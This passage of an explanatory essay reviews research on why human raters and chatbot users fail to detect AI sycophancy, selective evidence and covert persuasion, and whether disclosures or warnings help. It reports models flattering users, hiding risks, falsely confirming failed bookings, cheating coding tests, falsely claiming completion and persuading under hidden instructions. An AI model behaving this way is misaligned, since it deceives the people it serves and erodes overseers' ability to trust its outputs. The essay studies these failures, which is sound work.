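Neglecting the incentive may also lead raters to look for errors in the wrong places. An evaluator who accepted the invented statistics could have looked for them in the passage, and remembering that training rewards impressive evidence would have given that evaluator a reason to check the statistics first. A reminder of the incentive could therefore improve error-finding as well as confidence. Recording what raters check, as the team did for programs, would help to show whether neglect has this effect.

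### What raters reward

Training can exploit raters only through features they reward, and researchers had studied those features before the experiment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements about which outputs contained errors, so a confident tone can make a mistake harder to notice. Overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy and inconsistency. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report that human evaluators, like many reward models, are strongly biased towards formatting such as lists, links, bold text and emojis.

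Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters reward agreement. They used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of human preferences, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the preferred reply. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

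In another test, Sharma and colleagues asked crowd-workers to choose between two replies to someone who had stated a misconception. One reply corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and the other convincingly agreed with it. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. This was probably not because they enjoyed flattery, since the replies were addressed to someone else. They had no internet access and probably couldn't tell which reply was right. The agreeing replies were also exceptionally persuasive, because the team had instructed a model to agree and picked the best of 4,096 attempts. The test therefore resembles instructed persuasion more than ordinary training.

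The preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured agreement more often, scoring the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It did so less often when the correction included an explanation, but still in 45% of cases for the hardest misconceptions. Further training against this model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

The later paper *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than these results imply, and often justified. The researchers graded replies in three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. Unlike most earlier work, they also recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

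| Preferred reply, compared with the alternative | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters often strongly preferred agreement when the user was right, which is not a rating error. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while raters in Community Alignment favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. How a developer recruits and instructs raters may therefore matter as much as any general human preference for agreement, although the datasets also differ in their questions and replies.

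Optimisation can still turn a weak preference into a noticeable change. In HH-RLHF, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the comparisons in which the two replies differed. If a reward model learned this as a preference for agreement in general, the formulas given earlier imply that one round of training with β = 1 would raise the share of agreeable replies from 40% to about 49%. The reward model might not distinguish agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones, so training could spread agreement to invalid claims even though raters had rewarded it for good reasons.

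Sycophancy in a finished model is weak evidence about the people who rated it, because some sycophancy has nothing to do with human raters. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge, scoring guides that emphasised values such as empathy produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than guides that played them down. They had picked values likely to have this effect. Across 14 finished models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

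### Feedback from users

Some developers also train on feedback from a chatbot's users, who, unlike paid raters, have a personal stake in the conversation. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users rewarded false booking confirmations and support for harmful wishes. In another setting, users hesitated over a risky choice, such as skipping a medicine after an organ transplant. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had been through safety training and behaved well in almost every case.

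The misplaced approval has different causes in the booking and drug-use settings, and neither case demonstrates incentive neglect. A user who can't see that the booking tool has failed lacks the information to catch the lie. A user who wants encouragement to take drugs may like receiving it, and might approve just as readily after learning how the model was trained.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment is that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.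 The company has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

Before release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. If users reward a flaw during training, asking similar users whether they like the result is unlikely to expose it.

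The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Users may also have trouble recognizing the flattery, since *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased. The episode shows that approval can rise as a model gets worse, but it doesn't provide a false positive rate. Many users may have enjoyed the replies without judging their accuracy.

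### The errors that survive

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give a more general reason to expect raters to miss a growing share of errors. Much of the AI safety research that AI systems might carry out has no clear standard of success, and people misjudge it in systematic ways. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors they catch, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those they are least likely to notice. Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of errors even if no single error becomes harder to spot.

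Suppose a model's outputs contain equal numbers of obvious and subtle errors. A rater catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, and never rejects a correct output. Training then removes most of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones.

| Out of 100 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 10 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the rater misses | 9 | 8.2 |
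| False positive rate | 45% | 68% |
| Chance that an approved output is wrong | 10% | 9% |

The false positive rate rises steeply, yet the model has improved and the rater's approval has become slightly more reliable, so the rater would be wrong to trust approved outputs less. The right conclusion for raters depends on whether the total number of errors has fallen. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, that number barely changed, so approving more of the errors made approval less informative.

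Williams and colleagues saw something like this selection when they tried to repair their training. They used GPT-4o-mini to screen out harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. In the booking setting, screening could stop the model from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. But the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the screen often let through and users would find harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's results on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

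People correct many errors after the first review, when a later experiment fails or a program crashes. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has progressed this way despite poor individual judgements, but they argue that safety research can't rely on later correction, because a mistaken assurance could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The argument is weaker for everyday rating work. A wrong medical answer can do harm before anyone corrects it, but a developer can still trace a complaint about it and change the training.

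The models in the main human experiment are small and old by current standards, and newer ones make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports from 2026 on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. A hurried rater might approve a false claim of success, but these figures don't measure how many people believed the models. Bowkis and colleagues say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they expect this to change as developers give models work that is harder to check.

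## Do people see an AI model as a speaker with something to gain?

Raters can take a model's incentive into account only if they realize it has one. A saver can easily imagine that a broker wants a commission, but a chatbot earns nothing and has no pride to protect, and some people consult one for that reason. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) quotes a user who said in 2023 that a chatbot's replies came from "analysis and data, not human emotions".

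People can discount a message without thinking about the speaker's motive. A saver might discount a broker's forecasts, for example, after noticing that they run high. But raters seldom find out which answers were wrong, so they depend more than the saver does on knowing why a model might mislead them.

### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had described on a Reddit forum, where members judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

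The flattering replies made people feel more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. People also rated these replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the article gives percentages, they trusted the flattering model's competence and integrity 6 to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

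In the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have rated the second chatbot lower because it condemned them unfairly. The first two experiments are less affected by this problem, because the critical reply matched the forum's verdict.

Stanford University's own account, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, says that participants found both kinds of AI objective "at the same rate" and concludes that they couldn't tell when a model was being too agreeable. The evidence for this is thin. In the appendix to a preprint of the research article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they used GPT-4o to search participants' written reflections for remarks about the AI being objective or unbiased. Such remarks appeared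 in 7% of reflections on the flattering model and 8% of reflections on the other. The researchers hadn't asked these participants to rate objectivity, and more than 90% didn't mention it.

The same Stanford account quotes Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, as saying that users "are aware that models behave in sycophantic and flattering ways" but not that this makes users more self-centred. Users could know about flattery in general and still miss it in the reply in front of them, much as patients accept that payments influence doctors but not their own doctor. The flattery is easier to miss because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model called this unconventional but attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

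The second experiment also tested whether distrust of AI protects people from flattery. Cheng and colleagues told half of the participants that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. Participants rated the replies labelled as AI about 0.6 points lower in quality and trusted the source's integrity about 1.1 points less. But the label did not significantly affect how much flattery changed their view of the quarrel.

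Participants who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected by flattery. This may be because people who assume an adviser is neutral don't discount what it says. The effect could also run in the other direction, since people convinced by a reply may then call its source objective.

### Agreement as a sign of fairness

Political conversations provide more direct evidence about perceived bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, one instructed to question them, or one with no special instructions, while a control group chatted about cats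 and dogs. The second covered abortion, immigration and healthcare. Participants saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, although the researchers had given both a slant.

It can be reasonable to suspect a speaker who disagrees. Suppose a user is 80% sure of a factual claim and thinks a chatbot may be honest and always correct, a flatterer that always agrees, or a contrarian that always disagrees. The table shows how likely the user should think the chatbot is to be honest, depending on what the user believed about chatbots beforehand.

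| User's prior belief about chatbots | Chance of honesty if it agrees | Chance of honesty if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| One third of each kind | 44% | 17% |
| 50% honest, 45% flatterers, 5% contrarians | 47% | 67% |

A user who doesn't know which way training pushes a chatbot should put more trust in one that agrees with them than in one that disagrees, but a user who knows that training on approval produces many flatterers and few contrarians should put more trust in one that disagrees. Even a user without that knowledge has no grounds for calling an agreeable chatbot unbiased, because its agreement raises the chance that it is a flatterer from 33% to 56%.

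Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that conversations with the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04. The chatbot with no special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. When Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts in the third experiment, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A rater who watches for a flattering tone could therefore overlook the one-sided facts that change people's beliefs.

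### Evidence chosen to please

One-sided facts can mislead even a perfect reasoner who mistakes them for a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths, in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a reasoner who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and receives examples chosen to fit it. The reasoner updates correctly on each example but assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world.

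Suppose 60% of people on a certain diet lose weight if the diet works, and 40% do if it doesn't. An undecided user guesses that it works and tells the chatbot so. The diet doesn't work, but the chatbot picks real cases as if the guess were right, so 60% of them are successes. Each success multiplies the user's odds that the diet works by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After six successes and four failures, the odds are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, and the user is 69% sure. After 30 successes and 20 failures, the user is 98% sure. A fair sample of 50 cases would typically contain 20 successes and leave the user only 2% sure. A user who knew how the chatbot picked its cases would learn nothing from the mix and stay at 50%.

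Another undecided user who guessed that the diet fails would become 98% sure that it fails. The average belief across the two users would still be 50%. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, evidence selected to fit people's guesses leaves their average belief unchanged while making each person more certain.

They tested the idea by giving 557 people a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Over the next two rounds, a chatbot supplied further sequences.

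| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 with no instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them were wrong. Checking facts would not have helped, because the misleading sequences were genuine examples of the rule. The comparison with random sequences is a little uncertain, since 16% of that group never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess. GPT-5.1 may also have treated a stated guess as a request to check it, which would not be flattery. Nobody told participants how the chatbot chose its sequences,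 so the experiment shows how assuming that evidence is impartial can mislead people, but not whether they would still assume this if they knew about the incentive.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much suspicion protects a user from flattery by simulating 100-round conversations between a chatbot and an ideal reasoner who starts out undecided. When the chatbot flattered in every round and could invent evidence, a trusting user became at least 99% sure of a falsehood in half of the conversations. A suspicious user, who estimated from the replies how often the chatbot flattered, reached that certainty much less often. The suspicious user's risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50% of replies were flattering, but it fell when flattery was more frequent because constant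 flattery is easy to detect.

The paper's title overstates the danger to a user who suspects the chatbot of flattery. A reasoner who starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot works can wrongly reach 99% confidence in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the rates of flattery the reasoner considers possible. Knowing that the chatbot may flatter therefore removes most of the danger for an ideal reasoner. The remaining danger is greater when the chatbot selects true facts than when it invents them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

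Real people respond less consistently. Chandra and colleagues summarise studies in which some users who noticed flattery took the chatbot less seriously, as they would a human yes-man. Others accepted the flattery, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

### Learning a chatbot's habits

Some users may have learned from experience to correct for flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as forecasting a company's earnings or sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer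 together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to push them apart.

A chatbot instructed to be more supportive raised the share of favourable considerations to 77%, and the convergence almost disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and correct for it, but treat any extra as information. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits this explanation. But convergence alone doesn't prove that anyone corrected for flattery, because the chatbot also gave people facts and objections they might not have considered.

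If the explanation is right, raters who have become used to one version of a model are vulnerable when training produces a more flattering one. They might not enjoy the change, though, since participants found the more supportive chatbot very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found that flattery beyond the usual level earned no extra approval. They assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two that were more flattering. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5). Ratings of the default and the two flattering versions did not differ significantly. In separate tests where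 a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most flattering version 9%.

The policy questions had no agreed answers, so these participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. The accuracy-first instructions may have made the model blunter, and Naveed and Fain can't separate dislike of its tone from dislike of disagreement. People can prefer flattery without being fooled by it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) offered people a choice of response styles. Most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

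### Flattery that people see through

Older research suggests that praise can affect people even when they know it is unrelated to their performance. In *Silicon Sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Some players believed that the computer's praise reflected how well they played, while others knew that it did not. Compared with players who received neutral feedback, both groups felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more. The experiment was small, and the players were judging themselves and the computer rather than the truth of an answer. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that raters who understand where a model's praise comes from will be unmoved by it.

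Recognising a motive may also change only part of a person's reaction. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, Chan and Sengupta (2010) gave people an advert in which a shop complimented their sense of style. On reflection, people discounted the compliment because the shop obviously wanted their business. But their automatic reaction to the shop stayed favourable, and it influenced their later behaviour more than their considered judgement did. This fits the two-step account of correspondence bias, and a rater in a hurry may likewise act on the first reaction.

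Vonk (2002), in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, found that people who were flattered thought better of the flatterer than onlookers did. Vonk attributed the difference mainly to the pleasure of believing a compliment, rather than to the flattered person being too preoccupied to notice the motive.

### From users to raters

Vonk's finding is mildly reassuring about raters who judge replies to other people's messages, because they are onlookers. It is less so about raters who write their own prompts, as many do, and users who click thumbs-up on advice about their own lives. Someone asking whether they behaved badly towards a friend has a stake in hearing that they didn't, while a rater checking an answer about tax law usually has no such stake, and their feelings don't affect whether the answer is right. The higher quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments therefore probably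 overstate how much flattery would raise the scores of factual answers.

The problem of selected evidence is more likely to affect raters. The number puzzle had a correct answer and involved nobody's reputation, yet nearly everyone who used the ordinary chatbot missed it. A factual answer can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because it leaves out facts that point the other way. On the other hand, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in convergence between matters of preference and decisions with a correct answer, and the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate on the latter. A flattering model can still be worth consulting when it has information the user lacks.

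Much less is known about what raters believe about training. The experiments with users measured only related things. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues measured knowledge of AI by how many models a person had heard of, and Conlon and Schwardmann asked how often people used AI and what they thought of it. Neither measure distinguishes people who know that training rewards approval from people who have only noticed that chatbots are polite. Jurafsky's remark that users know about flattery has the same limitation, because it concerns how models behave, not what causes the behaviour.

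Paid raters at least know that someone is collecting their judgements. But even those who know that the ratings train the model may see themselves as teachers correcting a pupil's mistakes, a view that gives them no reason to suspect the model of an ulterior motive. The economist Canice Prendergast argued in a 1993 theory of "yes men" that when a worker's pay depends on a manager's opinion, the worker has reason to report what the manager already believes. Raters are also in the manager's position, but those who see themselves as teachers may never ask whether the model is telling them what they want to hear.

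## Does telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduce its influence?

Raters who never consider a model's incentives might do so if someone pointed them out. Studies that tested this idea on chatbot users seem to conflict. Telling people that a chatbot had instructions to change their minds cut its effect on their political opinions by about half. A warning that a chatbot might flatter them made people trust it less, but did not clearly change their view of their own behaviour.

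### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Several of these experiments draw on the persuasion knowledge model, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. They argued that people learn over a lifetime how others try to influence them, and that what a speaker does takes on a different meaning once people recognise it as a persuasion tactic. A shop assistant's compliment, for example, then seems like part of the sale instead of a pleasant remark. A saver who realises that a broker quotes last year's returns to sell a fund will start to wonder about the years the broker left out.

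Under the model, recognizing a persuasion tactic changes how people respond but doesn't always make them resist. Friestad and Wright thought people use what they know about persuasion to reach their own goals, so a buyer who recognizes the compliment as a sales tactic may still buy a coat that fits. The model gives no formula for how much to discount a message, but it suggests that a disclosure will have little effect if people already know what it reveals.

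### Naming the machine and naming its purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two disclosures that differ in this way. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot's instructions, which had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, told it to use many facts and not to reveal its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after a chat of two to six rounds.

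One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, identifying the chatbot as an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this kind of notice since 2 August 2026. For a third group, the card also said that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would defend, quoted its instructions and disclosed that it had been told to hide its aim. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it couldn't adapt.

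| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label, intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in support for the policy | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Participants who knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Participants who remembered the disclosure | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's factual claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

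The AI label made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. After adjusting for participants' earlier opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that also telling participants the chatbot's intent and instructions reduced the shift in their opinions by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). These participants said they had looked harder for flaws in the arguments. They also wrote slightly more messages, so they weren't simply leaving early.

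Many participants sensed the persuasion without being told about it. Those who saw no disclosure averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale when asked afterwards how aware they had been of an attempt to influence them, and the full disclosure raised this by only about 0.6. The benefit may therefore have come from knowing which position the chatbot would defend, or from learning that it had orders to hide its aim. Readers in Fein and colleagues' experiments allowed for an essay writer's ulterior motives but not for the writer's instructions, and a chatbot with secret instructions resembles both cases. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the parts of the disclosure together, so they can't separate their effects.

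A much vaguer warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot that would argue about politics, some participants read that language models make honest mistakes, can follow prompts to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning didn't say what their own chatbot would do. In the second experiment, another group also learned which answer the chatbot would argue for. Compared with no warning, the general version reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points out of 100, and the specific version by 3.5. Both confidence intervals run from about zero to almost 7 points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two warnings.

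Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48%, but that figure may be too high. Opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and their pooled estimate is that warnings reduced this by 2.1 points, which suggests a cut of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the averaging method. Participants' trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall detectably.

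### Noticing persuasion and changing one's mind anyway

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could fit the topic into a conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and some then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36.

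In this study, "overt" describes how the chatbot behaved, not what the researchers disclosed. All participants had agreed to join a study that might expose them to persuasive information. Velez and colleagues don't mention telling those in the overt conversation anything more about the chatbot's aim or instructions. But these participants could tell what it was trying to do, and they still changed their minds. Compared with participants who had chatted about autumn, they agreed far more strongly that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations) and that the conversation felt biased (by 1.28).

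The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so the results don't show that openness makes persuasion ten times stronger. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. When the covert chatbot did raise it, the sentences naming it typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Covert persuasion had a larger effect in an earlier test on the same platform, where Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss the target topic, social media, with the chatbot. Secret instructions to defend social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to instructions to be balanced. To learn what disclosure adds, the researchers would have had to tell a random half of the overt group about the chatbot's instructions.

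Chatbot users are partly protected because persuasive conversations are rare, but raters have to read every answer they receive. Training on approval may also make persuasion harder for raters to notice. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that the covert chatbot had answered by mentioning basic income, generated a second reply to each under the overt instructions, and scored both with a public reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. The gap came from cases where the overt reply also mentioned basic income, so the reward model seems to have penalised pushy advocacy. A model trained on those scores would tend to lose the clumsy persuasion that people recognise and keep the subtler kind.

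### Warnings about flattery

Flattery is subtler than political advocacy because it looks like ordinary support. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. About a quarter saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat throughout. It either identified the chatbot as an AI, warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or gave the same warning and added that such behaviour had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

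The AI label again had no detectable effect. The table shows how the two flattery warnings changed people's answers compared with no label. Effects are in standard deviations, and the last two rows include 95% confidence intervals.

| | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
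| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a flattering chatbot without reducing its influence. The evidence that its influence stays the same is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They had planned to treat effects below 0.15 as too small to matter, but the confidence intervals include a larger fall in people's belief that they were in the right. The estimated fall in that belief is also not much smaller than the fall in perceived objectivity, although only the fall in objectivity is statistically significant. The warnings failed most clearly on people's willingness to make amends, which the stronger warning did not noticeably change.

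Marvel and Ju found a similar result in political conversations. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, their *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) showed that warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident. When psychologists inoculate people, they usually go beyond a label by showing them a weakened example of a misleading argument and explaining what is wrong with it, so that they recognise the real thing later. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that such methods generally increase resistance to persuasion, so flattery may be an unusually hard case.

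Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and their warnings did not change that feeling. This fits the earlier finding that a shop's insincere compliment can influence customers who see through it. People may also doubt that flattery fools them, even if they accept that it fools others.

### Why the results differ

The political disclosure told Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants which position to be wary of, whereas someone who reads that a chatbot "may" wrongly agree with them has to decide whether it is doing so now. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning also reduced persuasion. But their chatbot then argued for one side, which would have shown people where the bias lay. A flattering chatbot gives fewer clues, since an honest adviser would also agree with someone who had behaved well.

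Resisting the chatbot also required different things of people in the two settings. They could resist political persuasion by keeping the opinion they already had. To resist flattery, they had to consider that they might have treated a friend or partner badly, which is harder to accept than a view on housing policy.

The flattery experiment may also have had less influence to remove. It had no group with a neutral chatbot, so its results don't measure how much the flattery changed people's judgements. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received flattering replies felt more in the right than people who received critical ones, by at least 1 point out of 7. If half of a 1-point gap came from the criticism, flattery added half a point, and a warning that halved its effect would remove a quarter of a point. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is a fall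 of 0.17 standard deviations, which is inside the confidence intervals for both warnings. On these assumptions, a flattery warning could reduce influence by the same proportion as the political disclosure without the experiment detecting it.

Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. Someone who has just read that a chatbot wants to change their opinion may be reluctant to admit that it succeeded. Likewise, participants warned about flattery can easily guess the expected answer to a question about the chatbot's objectivity, but much less easily the expected answer to one about a quarrel. This tendency could produce both sets of results even if no one's beliefs had changed. It probably doesn't explain everything, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's informed participants also disagreed more often during the chat itself. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment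 also asked participants to choose which of two charities would receive a $100 donation. That is a somewhat better test than stated opinion, but the choice was only one of five items in their average.

The flattery warning is the closer of the two main experiments to what a developer could tell raters, because a model trained on approval has no secret position to reveal. But the subject matter of rating is closer to that of the political experiments, because raters mostly judge claims about the world rather than their own conduct. Orchinik and Rand's general warning resembles rating in both respects, so it gives some reason to expect that a warning would make raters more sceptical.

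Ibrahim and colleagues also asked participants to rate the quality of the chatbot's responses, the closest any of these experiments came to what human raters do. The stronger warning lowered those ratings by 0.14 standard deviations. But every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have lowered ratings of honest replies just as much.

### Why a smaller effect isn't always a better one

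A disclosure that halves a chatbot's influence may still leave people too trusting, or it may make them too sceptical. The chatbot in the intent-disclosure experiment relied mostly on facts. An automated check found 12,681 factual claims in its messages and rated 95.7% of them accurate. True facts can justify a change of mind even when the speaker chose them to persuade, but how large a change depends partly on how many facts the speaker had to choose from.

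Suppose a policy is equally likely to work or fail. Each study of it has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the policy works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A chatbot told to defend the policy shows the user one favourable study whenever it can find one. A user who thinks the chatbot chose the study at random will be 70% sure that the policy works. But if two studies exist, the chatbot will find a favourable one 91% of the time when the policy works (1 − 0.3²) and 51% of the time when it doesn't (1 − 0.7²), so the user should be only 64% sure (0.91 / (0.91 + 0.51)).

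| Studies the chatbot could choose from | Finds a favourable one if the policy works | Finds a favourable one if it fails | How sure the user should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 64% |
| 3 | 97% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83% | 55% |

Suppose a disclosure leads users to halve their response, so that they move from 50% to 60% instead of 70%. That correction is right if the chatbot had three studies to choose from, too large if it had one or two, and too small if it had five. Users rarely know how many studies the chatbot had, and they can't learn this from a disclosure of its aim.

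For political opinions, nobody can calculate the right answer. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, support rose by 12.6 points without disclosure and by 6.3 with the full disclosure. The disclosure helped if a fair hearing of the evidence would have raised average support by less than about 9.5 points, the midpoint of those two figures; if by more, it left people further from where they should have been. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr show that disclosure reduces influence, which matters if the aim is to protect voters from campaigns, but their experiment can't establish that people discounted what the chatbot said by the right amount.

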